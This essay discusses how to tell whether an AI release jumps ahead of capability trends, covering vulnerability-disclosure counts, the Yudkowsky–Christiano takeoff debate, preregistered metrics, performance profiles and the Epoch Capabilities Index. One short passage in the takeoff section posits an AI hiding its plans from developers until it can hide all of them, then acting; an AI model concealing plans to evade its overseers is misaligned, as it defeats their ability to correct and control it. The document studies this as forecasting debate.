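Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers every organisation that reports flaws to the public database. High- and critical-severity disclosures averaged 1,464 a month in 2024 and 1,634 a month in 2025, a rise of about 12%, and then reached 8,492 in October 2026. At 12% a year, disclosures would have taken 15 years to rise from the 2025 average to that level. By the years-of-progress formula, they were almost 14 years ahead of an exponential trend and about 39 years ahead of a linear one. The trend rests on only two yearly averages, but even the lower figure exceeds AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which language models almost never reach on benchmarks.

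Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend on a capability index, but the count of disclosed flaws was 14 years ahead. The two differ partly because the number of flaws people find depends on how hard they look. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software with the model. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show off Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

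The timing is also unclear. Poleg (2026), who tracks disclosures from twenty major vendors, notes that the rise had already begun by February, two months before the announcement. Some partners were using the model before April, which could explain part of the early rise. GPT-5.5 and later models probably added to the rise afterwards. Changes in reporting can also move the count. For example, Linux began assigning its own entries in February 2024 and then reported thousands of bug fixes.

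If a jump on one important metric is enough, Mythos Preview counts as a jump. But the evidence about the model itself is a modest seven-month lead in writing exploits. The much larger rise in disclosures matters more to the people who run the software, but it reflects the whole industry's spending and several models, so we can't credit it to one release.

### Which metrics should be smooth?

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued at length about whether very powerful AI would arrive gradually, and the gap between a model's test scores and its effects was central to the argument. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has warned about the dangers of AI for decades. Christiano helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins the story with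 Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist who expected an AI revolution as gradual as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions.

Christiano expected a metric to improve smoothly if many people were already spending heavily to improve it. He argued that before anyone builds a system worth a hundred billion dollars, someone will probably make money from a slightly worse one. He therefore predicted that world economic output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year.

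He expected jumps in areas where people had spent little money. For example, he thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, made a jump because a large laboratory had entered a field of mostly individual programmers, though he estimated the jump at only a few years of progress. He also expected sudden changes in qualities that nobody was trying to improve. AI Impacts' data fit this, since features of products had far more discontinuities than overall performance did.

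Yudkowsky replied that you can always find something that changed smoothly, but this doesn't mean the effects will be smooth. For example, if a nuclear reactor's multiplication factor (the average number of new fissions that each fission causes) rises from 0.999 to 1.001, the reaction goes from dying out to growing exponentially. He made a similar argument about an AI's strategy. If it could hide only 95% of its plans from its developers, it would have a reason to wait, but once it could hide all of them, it would have a reason to act.

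Yudkowsky also thought that investors often fail to foresee where a breakthrough will happen, as with the Wright brothers' aeroplane. He didn't find economic output reassuring, because he expected regulation and slow adoption to keep it on trend until AI was already powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

The two agreed fairly well about benchmarks in the near future, where both would extend existing trends. They disagreed about whether smooth scores imply smooth effects.

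The history of transatlantic travel supports Yudkowsky's point about thresholds. AI Impacts finds that the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was 351 years ahead of the trend in how fast people could send a military payload across the ocean. Aeroplanes had been improving for 16 years, but they couldn't replace ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles non-stop. When they could, all their gains in speed showed up in the transatlantic trend at once. But someone who tracked the speed and range of aeroplanes separately could have seen the jump coming.

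Readers of the exchange had a similar argument about GPT-3. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, plotted models' scores on the Penn Treebank, an old test of how well a model predicts text, and found that GPT-3 was one or two years ahead of the trend. He considered this a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the score was irrelevant to GPT-3's importance, which came from new abilities such as learning a task from a few examples. Nobody, Branwen said, had used the trend to predict when those abilities would appear. Barnett found it a bit suspicious that the jump was in something hard to measure rather than in something easy to measure.

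The 2026 disclosure counts are a partial answer to Barnett, because they are a measurable effect that rose much more suddenly than the capability behind it. But they also support Christiano's view, because a sudden rise in spending probably caused part of the increase.

Another event from 2026 fits both views. In late July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The models used at least three previously unknown flaws. The attack was sudden, but Epoch AI argues that benchmarks and expert assessments had already suggested that frontier models could carry out such an attack.

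This argument best supports judging a release's capability separately from its effects. A benchmark jump is evidence about the model, but effects may jump because of a threshold, a change in spending or wider access, even if the model is exactly on trend.

### Choosing the metrics before the release

Christiano's main complaint about Yudkowsky was that Yudkowsky said events had proved him right without having made specific predictions. Judging releases has the same problem if people choose the important metric after seeing the scores, because they can nearly always find one that jumped.

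Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found that they disagreed about whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by the end of 2025. In late 2021, Yudkowsky gave it a chance of at least 16% and Christiano about 8%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He wrote down a rule for deciding which problem was the hardest, so that nobody could choose it after seeing the results.

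In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, all but the hardest, which was enough for gold. The result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano, but only by a factor of about two, because Yudkowsky had given it roughly twice the probability. The improvement also looks less sudden if you count problems instead of medals, because Google DeepMind's systems had solved four of the six in 2024 and missed gold by one point.

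Researchers can choose their metrics in advance in the same way when they test models. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports four preregistered studies, meaning the researchers wrote down their plans before seeing the results. In the third study, they divided 40 comparisons into groups. Only the confirmatory comparisons, which test the main claims, had to meet the strict standard for multiple comparisons. Their confidence levels of 98.75%, 99.375% and 99.58% match a 5% error rate divided among 4, 8 and 12 comparisons. Descriptive comparisons got ordinary 95% intervals, and exploratory ones got no verdict.

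The researchers also checked each result on a second set of questions. In one confirmatory comparison, on a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, the result was clear on the main test but not on the second set, so they labelled the replication inconclusive.

The same approach would work for a model release. Before the launch, an analyst could publish a list of three metrics, with a trend line and a threshold for each, and treat every other benchmark as exploratory. Correcting for three metrics instead of 20 would make real jumps easier to detect. With five earlier scores on each benchmark, a jump would have to be 3.7 standard errors above the trend rather than 7.5.

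AI companies also set capability thresholds in advance, but these are useful for deciding whether a model is dangerous, not whether it was a jump. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards if a model reaches a "High" level of capability in cybersecurity. A model can reach that level while exactly on trend, or fall short of it while far ahead of trend.

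The main risk of fixing benchmarks in advance is that they may be the wrong ones by the time the model comes out. Someone testing for a cybersecurity jump in early April 2026 would probably have chosen established benchmarks such as Cybench and CyberGym. Epoch AI says that Mythos Preview essentially saturated both, so neither could measure how far ahead it was. ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which showed much larger gains, came out later. An analyst could reduce this problem by fixing only the skill to be measured and the rules for adding new benchmarks.

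The number of disclosed flaws would have been a better metric in one respect, because the data go back years and the count has no maximum. It would have shown a large jump in the summer of 2026, but not which model caused the jump or how much extra spending was behind it.

A release that gains a little everywhere will usually fail this rule too. If it is one standard error above trend on every benchmark, it will miss a threshold of 3.7 on whichever three the analyst picked. It would be more likely to pass if one of the chosen metrics were an average of many benchmarks, because an average is less noisy than a single score.

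## What does the full spread of results across metrics show?

Counting jumps reduces each metric to a yes or no. With a threshold of one year, a model that is 11 months ahead of trend on all 20 of its benchmarks has no jumps, while a model that is 13 months ahead on one benchmark and slightly behind on the other 19 has one jump. The first model is more surprising, but it gets the lower count. Publishing the years of progress for every metric, and not just the largest figure, would avoid this.

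A report of this kind would first list the metrics and the reason for including each one. It would then give the years of progress on every metric, sorted from largest to smallest, including negative values. Below that, it would give the median (the middle value), the quartiles (which cut off the top and bottom quarters), and the share of metrics above each threshold.

Here is that report for GPT-4, using the years of progress over the best earlier prompted models:

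| | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted values | 6.1, 0.3, −0.2, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5, −0.6 | 11.0, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.2, −0.6 |
| Median | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| Lower and upper quartiles | −0.5 and 0.3 | −0.2 and 0.7 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Above 0 years | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Above 6 months | 1 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Above 1 year | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Above 10 years | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

GPT-4 was close to trend on a typical benchmark, in both percentage points and log-odds. The mean is farther from trend only because of HellaSwag. The other six benchmarks average −0.3 years in percentage points and almost exactly zero in log-odds.

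The reasons for including each metric would look weak in this case. All seven benchmarks are in the table because OpenAI reported them, and OpenAI had an interest in the result.

### Performance profiles

Researchers in reinforcement learning faced a similar problem before language models were common. They tested programs on a set of tasks, often old Atari games, and published the mean or median score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed how misleading those single numbers could be.

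Agarwal and colleagues mainly studied Atari 100k, a set of 26 games in which a program gets only two to three hours of practice per game. They trained five well-known programs 100 times each, whereas most papers had trained each program three or five times. They then drew small samples from the results to see how much a published median would vary, and found that researchers would need 50 to 100 training runs to estimate the median precisely. One program, DER, was probably better than another, OTR, although OTR had the higher published median.

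Their main remedy is the performance profile, a curve that shows the whole set of scores. With $M$ tasks and $N$ training runs on each, the height of the curve at a threshold $\tau$ is the share of all runs that scored above it:

$$\text{height at } \tau = \frac{\text{number of runs that scored above } \tau}{M \times N}$$

The scores are on a scale where random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. If one program's curve is above another's everywhere, that program is better at every threshold, but more often the curves cross. For instance, IQN seemed better than Rainbow at thresholds of twice the human score or more, and worse below that.

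When people need a single number, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. One extreme game can dominate an ordinary mean. For example, two of the Atari programs scored more than 50 times the human level on *James Bond*. The median can be too insensitive, because a program could score zero on almost half the games without changing it.

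A method called the bootstrap can put an interval around each number. It repeatedly draws runs at random from the existing ones for each task, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the summary each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. This worked well with as few as ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

Several published comparisons looked much weaker after this. On the full Atari benchmark, the program M-IQN had been reported to have a better median than Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped heavily. On the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, most programs did not consistently rank above the ones they were supposed to improve on. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, the program UCB-DrAC had only a 40–50% chance of beating its predecessor PLR on a random task, and several other claimed improvements were only 50–70% likely.

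A profile for a model release would use metrics instead of tasks and years of progress instead of game scores. The rows for 0 years, 6 months, 1 year and 10 years in the GPT-4 table are four points on the profile. GPT-4's interquartile mean is −0.3 years when scores are measured in percentage points and 0.1 years when they are measured in log-odds, about the same as its median.

The bootstrap is harder to apply here because a company trains and releases a model only once, but we can resample the benchmarks instead. For GPT-4's seven values in percentage points, this gives a 95% interval of −0.5 to 0.3 years for the median and about −0.4 to 2.5 years for the mean. The median is therefore consistent with a model that is on trend or a few months ahead or behind, while the mean depends mostly on how many times each resample includes HellaSwag.

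Even the interval for the median is probably too narrow. Resampling treats the seven benchmarks as independent, and it doesn't account for how the results might have differed if OpenAI had trained GPT-4 again from a different random starting point.

### Every reasonable analysis

The distribution of results across metrics still depends on the scale, baseline and start date chosen for each metric. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) describes a way to show the effect of such choices. The analyst lists every reasonable way to analyse the data, runs them all, and plots the results in order of size, marking which choices led to each. The analyst then tests whether the results as a whole could have come from data with no effect.

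They tried this on a well-known finding that hurricanes with more feminine names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. They identified five decisions, such as which storms to leave out and how to measure the femininity of a name, and combined the options into 1,728 reasonable analyses. The estimated effect ranged from one fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of the 1,728 were statistically significant in that direction. If names made no difference, about 86 would be significant at the 5% level on average.

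To test all the results together, they shuffled the names among the storms, which removes any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled dataset. Model releases can't be shuffled this way, but an analyst could simulate benchmark histories in which the new release is on trend apart from the usual scatter, and see how often the full set of analyses gives results as strong as the real ones.

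Multiverse analysis is a closely related method in machine learning. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) applied it to claims about which optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, works best. The answer depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

MMLU shows what a specification curve for a release would look like. There are two scales, three possible first scores (GPT-3, UnifiedQA and Gopher) and four versions of the last score before GPT-4, which makes 24 analyses. Each cell gives the range of GPT-4's lead, in years, across the three first scores:

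| Last score before GPT-4 | Percentage points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| U-PaLM | 0.8 to 1.1 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5, dated November 2022 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5, dated March 2022 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

GPT-4 is ahead of trend in 23 of the 24 analyses, with a median lead of 0.8 years, and it is more than a year ahead in six. The lead depends most on the choice of last score, averaging 1.2 years with U-PaLM and 0.3 years with GPT-3.5 dated March 2022. Changing the scale or the first score moves the average by less than half a year.

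But not everyone would accept all 24 as reasonable. If a jump means beating the frontier score, only the Flan-PaLM row is valid, and GPT-4's lead is between 0.2 and 0.9 years. Someone who wants to know what ChatGPT users noticed would defend the GPT-3.5 rows. Simonsohn and colleagues' method shows how much of a result comes from arbitrary choices, but they don't claim it settles disagreements like this one, where the choices aren't arbitrary.

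Publishing the numbers also matters when a result falls close to a threshold. Ho and colleagues' detector reports an acceleration only if the rate of progress at least doubles. On real data, it measured a 1.95-fold increase starting in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That isn't an acceleration by their rule, but a reader who sees the number will probably conclude that the rate of progress nearly doubled.

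### Four metrics and eight curves

A jump is measured relative to a trend, so judging a release depends partly on whether progress has already sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined this question with four metrics: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

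Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each metric. One was a straight line. Another used two lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A third was a straight line that could bend once. The other five steepen over time. They range from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date.

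The data also came in four versions, in case the choice of data points affected the answer:

| Version | Data points |
|---|---|
| Record scores | every model that beat all earlier ones |
| Named releases | main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| Daily maximum | the best score available on each day |
| Daily interpolation | a straight line drawn between one record and the next, read off daily |

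The daily interpolation is there because companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress even if it isn't.

A more flexible curve nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later releases. It fitted each curve to the early part of the data, measured its errors on the releases that followed, added one more data point, and repeated. It had chosen in advance to use errors within six months as the main measure. It then checked whether a different curve would win if it dropped single data points or a tenth of the data at a time.

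Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence that progress had sped up, and this held across all four versions of the data. On those three, a pair of separate lines fit best, with reasoning models making a one-off gain over other models and then improving two to three times as fast. Several steepening curves fit almost as well on individual metrics, so the exact current rate of progress is unclear.

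WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because of the benchmark's unusual conditions. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of task. Another possible explanation is that the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration might have missed a real change.

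The agreement between the other three is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them lean towards programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that developers have targeted these areas, and that they suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Progress may not have sped up on tasks where answers are harder to check. The odd result on WeirdML V2 points towards this possibility, which a reader who saw only "three out of four" would miss.

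Epoch AI also says that its split between reasoning models and others isn't clean. Over the same few months, developers began using more computing power to answer each question and more reinforcement learning, so Epoch AI can't tell from the study which change was responsible.

A change in the trend makes a release harder to judge. Suppose progress becomes 2.5 times as fast and a new model comes out six months after the last one. The new model will represent 15 months of progress at the old rate, so it will be nine months ahead of what the old trend would predict from the previous model. If releases continue at the same interval, each later model will also be about nine months ahead by this measure, though none will be a jump relative to the new trend.

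### When the benchmarks distort the spread

Saturated benchmarks lower the whole distribution of results. Even a perfect score on all seven benchmarks in March 2023 would have put GPT-4 a median of only 0.7 years ahead of the trend measured in percentage points.

Saturation is common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 were highly saturated. Their index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models, $s_1 - s_5$, with the standard error that the limited number of questions would produce:

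$$S = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right)$$

The index is near 1 when the top models are too close to separate and near 0 when they are far apart. The figure of 29 depends on the cautious assumption that a benchmark with $n$ questions is only as precise as one with $\sqrt{n}$. A 500-question benchmark on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 90% has an index of 0.67 under this assumption and practically zero without it. When Akhtar and colleagues dropped the assumption, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

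Their definition also differs a little from the one that matters for jumps. If the top models all score about 40%, the index is high, but the next model could still score much higher, because only a score near the maximum limits the possible gain.

One solution is to leave out saturated benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which tracks how often eight developers improve on 24 benchmarks, stops counting MMLU, GSM-8K and BIG-Bench Hard after the last new record on each. A count of jumps could include a benchmark only if a perfect score would pass the threshold. With a one-year threshold, that leaves MMLU, HellaSwag and WinoGrande for GPT-4. Its median on those three is 0.3 years, compared with −0.3 on all seven.

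Another solution is to change the trend line. Krakauer fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves to frontier scores and used a statistical criterion to choose between them. An S-shaped curve allows for slower gains near the top, but fitting one requires enough data to show where the slowdown begins, which young benchmarks rarely have. He also notes that benchmarks saturate at different times, so the set of informative ones keeps changing, which makes it harder to compare a 2026 model's spread with GPT-4's.

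Missing scores can bias the results because developers choose which scores to publish and testers often skip benchmarks that have become too easy. Akhtar and colleagues list selective reporting among the limitations of their data. The best protection is probably to calculate the median twice, first treating every missing result as the lowest and then as the highest. If GPT-4 had been missing scores on three more benchmarks, its median in percentage points would be between −0.45 and 0.05 years, so the verdict would be the same. The mean can't be bounded this way, because a single missing score could be as extreme as HellaSwag.

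Counting near-duplicate benchmarks separately gives some skills too much weight, which can change the median a lot. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters*, 38% of benchmarks reuse existing benchmarks or exams. Claude Mythos Preview was 10, 3, 1.2, 0, 0 and 0 months ahead of trend on the six individual benchmarks in the May comparison. If it were also seven months ahead on each of the four exploit-writing benchmarks, the median of all ten would be five months. Counting those four as one would lower it to 1.2 months.

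Simonsohn and colleagues' rule of keeping only one analysis from any redundant group would also work for benchmarks. Another option is to keep every benchmark, take the median within each skill, and then take the median across skills. Either way, someone has to decide which benchmarks belong together, and should do so before the launch.

Many benchmarks contain faulty tasks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had an AI agent check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It found that 25.7% of the tasks had major problems, the kind that make a task impossible to solve. In one typical example, the instructions say to sort some records, but the test accepts only one order, which the instructions never specify. The rate was 14% in coding, 13% in mathematics and 42% in both medicine and safety. Removing the faulty tasks changed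 the ranking of models and raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%.

Some of these flags are probably wrong. People checked seven of the flagged tasks on another coding benchmark by hand, and 8 of the agent's 11 findings held up fully. But even a much lower rate of faults would matter, because impossible tasks hide progress at high scores. If a quarter of a benchmark's tasks are impossible, a model that goes from 70% to 73% has raised its odds of success on the solvable tasks 2.6-fold, while its odds on the whole benchmark have risen by only 16%.

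Fixing a benchmark makes its old and new scores no longer comparable. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed. Epoch AI's April study of acceleration had used the version with the errors in its mathematics index. To measure a trend on the new version, someone has to retest the earlier models on it.

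Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every published leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes the results of any audit, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset of the tasks. His main example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026.

Epoch AI has begun to do some of this auditing in its Benchmark Reviews, which rate other people's benchmarks as verified, flawed or lacking enough information. As of September 2026, it had rated 4 of 15 benchmarks as verified and 9 as flawed. An analyst could publish the spread of results once for all benchmarks and once for the verified ones, but with only four verified benchmarks, one unusual score could shift the quartiles a lot.

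## What does a single combined index show?

Even with the full spread of results, a reader has to weigh a dozen numbers, and the median can change when someone adds or drops a benchmark. With a composite index, a reader can judge a release with one calculation, and there is no long list of metrics to search for a jump that happened by chance.

Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis both publish a combined index. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the easiest to examine because Epoch AI publishes the scores, the trend line and the uncertainty in both. By mid-2026, the ECI combined more than 50 benchmarks and covered 168 models released since the start of 2023.

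### From benchmark scores to one number

Ho and colleagues developed the method with researchers from Google DeepMind, which also funded the work. It adapts item response theory, a set of statistical methods for comparing people who sat different tests. Each language model has an ability, $\theta$, and each benchmark has a difficulty, $D$, and a slope, $\alpha$. The score that model $m$ should get on benchmark $b$ is:

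$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(\theta_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score changes as ability moves away from that point. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score 12% and one with an ability of 160 should score 88%. With a slope of 0.1, the same two models should score 27% and 73%.

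The formula can be rearranged so that the log-odds of a correct answer equal $\alpha_b(\theta_m - D_b)$. Ten more points of ability therefore add the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the model's starting ability.

Suppose a new model takes three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Model's score | Ability implied by that score alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 0.2 | 80% | 156.9 |
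| B | 160 | 0.1 | 40% | 155.9 |
| C | 125 | 0.2 | 98% | 144.5 |

The least-squares estimate of ability is 156.6, the value that brings the expected scores closest to the actual ones. Benchmark A has almost two-thirds of the weight in this estimate and B about a third, because A's steeper curve makes its score a more precise measure of ability.

The model's score of 98% on benchmark C would put it at 144.5 if C were the only test, but including C lowers the combined estimate by less than a hundredth of a point. Every strong model should score close to 100% on C, so the score can't separate an ability of 150 from one of 160. A saturated benchmark lowers a benchmark-by-benchmark count, as several did for GPT-4, but it barely affects an index like this one if the index also includes harder benchmarks.

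A combined index estimates a model's ability less precisely when the model scores near the top of a benchmark and there are no harder ones. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post that builds a simplified version of the ECI, gives an example from the private part of FrontierMath Tier 4. A score of 50% there would imply an ECI of 161.6 ± 0.75, while a score of 95% would imply 176 ± 4. The logistic curve is about five times flatter at 95% than at 50%, so the same noise in the score produces about five times as much uncertainty in the ability estimate.

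In the real index, Epoch AI has to estimate the difficulties and slopes together with the abilities. It does this by minimising the sum of squared differences between expected and actual scores, over every pair of model and benchmark that has a score. Two models therefore don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took 2 and 3, their scores on benchmark 2 help show how hard 1 and 3 are.

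Missing scores can still bias the result, because developers may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and by using independent leaderboards, which report scores however they turn out. It also requires at least four benchmark scores before it gives a model an ECI.

To measure the uncertainty, Epoch AI has refitted the index to many bootstrap samples. GPT-5.5 Pro's ECI, for example, was 161.7 in September 2026, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a newer version that estimates a probability distribution for the models' abilities. Barry writes that this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

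The method assumes that a single ability explains all the scores, but the first component explained only about half the variation in Epoch AI's own data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* shows that the assumption fails when people are added to the scale. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and near chance on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, and no single ability can produce both patterns. The problem is smaller among models, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI even if it is excellent in its own field.

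The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The choice of units doesn't affect years of progress, because doubling their size would halve both the gain and the past yearly rate. The index also has no maximum score, so unlike a percentage, it always leaves room for a jump.

In theory, a ten-point gain on Epoch AI's index should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but other things people care about may not rise linearly with the index. For example, when Epoch AI launched it, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

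### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted one line to the record scores of reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and another to the record scores of other models since GPT-4. The reasoning line rises by about 14 points a year and the other by about 6.

The table compares some of the record scores with the reasoning line. The last two models came out after Epoch AI had fitted it.

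| Model | Release | ECI | Trend on that date | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 | 1.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 152.4 | −1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 | 1.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 | 0.6 |
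| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 174 | 167.9 | 5.2 |

GPT-6 Astra was almost exactly on trend. Its score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Lee also reports separate indexes for mathematics, where GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170, and software engineering, where its 164 was below Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematics score of 170 means that the model did as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. The general trend doesn't reach 170 until January 2027, so GPT-6 Astra was about four months ahead of it in mathematics, though mathematics may have a trend of its own.

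Claude Fable 5.2 was about five months (0.43 years) ahead of the trend line. Its lead was more than three times the largest lead among the 13 records used to fit the line. Those 13 leads are a little too small because each record pulled the line towards itself, but that can't explain most of the difference.

Epoch AI's 90% interval for 9 November runs from 164.4 to 173.9, so an on-trend model would have a 5% chance of scoring above 173.9. Fable 5.2's published score is 174, but because of rounding its exact score could be on either side of that limit, so the published score doesn't show whether the lead is significant.

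The ordinary prediction interval is much narrower than Epoch AI's. The 13 records typically lie about 1.2 points from the line, or roughly one month of progress. Allowing for the time between the last record and November, the standard error of the prediction is about 1.4 points. Fable 5.2 is 4.3 standard errors above the line, and an excess that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand releases. By this calculation, the index could detect a lead of just over two months, compared with about five months using Epoch AI's interval.

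Epoch AI's interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty in the index. For each of 500 bootstrap samples, Epoch AI takes the refitted scores, fits a new line and calculates how far the records scatter around it. It then averages the 500 resulting distributions:

$$P(\text{score} \le x) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} T_i\!\left(\frac{x-\hat{x}_i}{s_i}\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the score that the line in sample $i$ predicts for the release date, and $s_i$ is the typical distance of that sample's records from the line. $T_i$ uses Student's t distribution to turn the gap between $x$ and the prediction into a probability. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the average.

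This probably makes the interval too wide for judging a jump. In a sample where all the recent models score unusually high, the line is higher in November, but Fable 5.2 would probably score higher too. A better test would calculate the new model's lead separately in each sample and count how often that lead is above zero, or above a threshold. The change to a Bayesian model, which compares language models directly, should make this test easier.

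#### Scores that move after the release

A bigger problem is that the 174 and the trend line may come from different versions of the index. Epoch AI fits all the scores jointly, so adding new models and benchmarks can change an old model's score even if its results haven't changed. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, had 161.1 points at the start of September and 162 in Lee's later comparison.

Small shifts in scores can change which releases count as records. An Epoch AI analysis of models up to June 2026 put Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, just behind GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3. In the September version, Fable 5 had 162.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7, which made Fable 5 a record retroactively.

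The shift matters more for Fable 5.2. When it came out, the previous high was 169, three points above the score that Lee gives for GPT-6 Astra. Either a refit had raised GPT-6 Astra's score or a newer model had passed it. If a refit raised all the recent models by three points, the trend line would have been near 171 in November. Fable 5.2's lead would then be about two and a half months instead of five, or 2.2 standard errors on the narrower interval. GPT-6 Astra at 169 would look about three months ahead of September's unshifted line, but only because the comparison mixes two versions of the index.

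AI Impacts' formula, which measures from the previous record, also gives a smaller lead. If the previous record of 169 was set in early September, Fable 5.2 gained five points in 67 days, when the trend would have added 2.6. That puts it two months ahead of the trend, or more if the record was set later.

The index supports a lead of roughly two to five months, though Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is only one data point. Using an index avoids searching many benchmarks for a jump, but there is still some selection from searching many releases. About seven models set ECI records in 2026, and if each had a 5% chance of a false jump, the chance of at least one would be about 30%.

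A lead on the index also doesn't show how useful a model is. If the time horizon still doubled with every five points, as it used to, Fable 5.2's six extra points would mean a time horizon more than twice as long as the trend predicted. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models with the highest ECI. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

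### GPT-4 on the index

The ECI is much less useful for judging whether GPT-4 broke an earlier trend, because its standard data start in 2023. GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1. Epoch AI starts its trend for non-reasoning models with GPT-4, which it considers the first genuinely frontier model in those data, so the trend includes no earlier models for comparison.

A single combined index can show where GPT-4 stood relative to the models that followed. GPT-4 was 3.2 points above the line through the records set by non-reasoning models from March 2023 to February 2025, or about six months ahead of it. This comparison could only be made in hindsight, and GPT-4's own score helped set the line.

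For an earlier analysis, Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 by accepting older models with as few as three benchmark scores. It considered going back further, but found only two models for 2019 and 2020. These are the records up to GPT-4 in the extended data:

| Model | Developer | Date | ECI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
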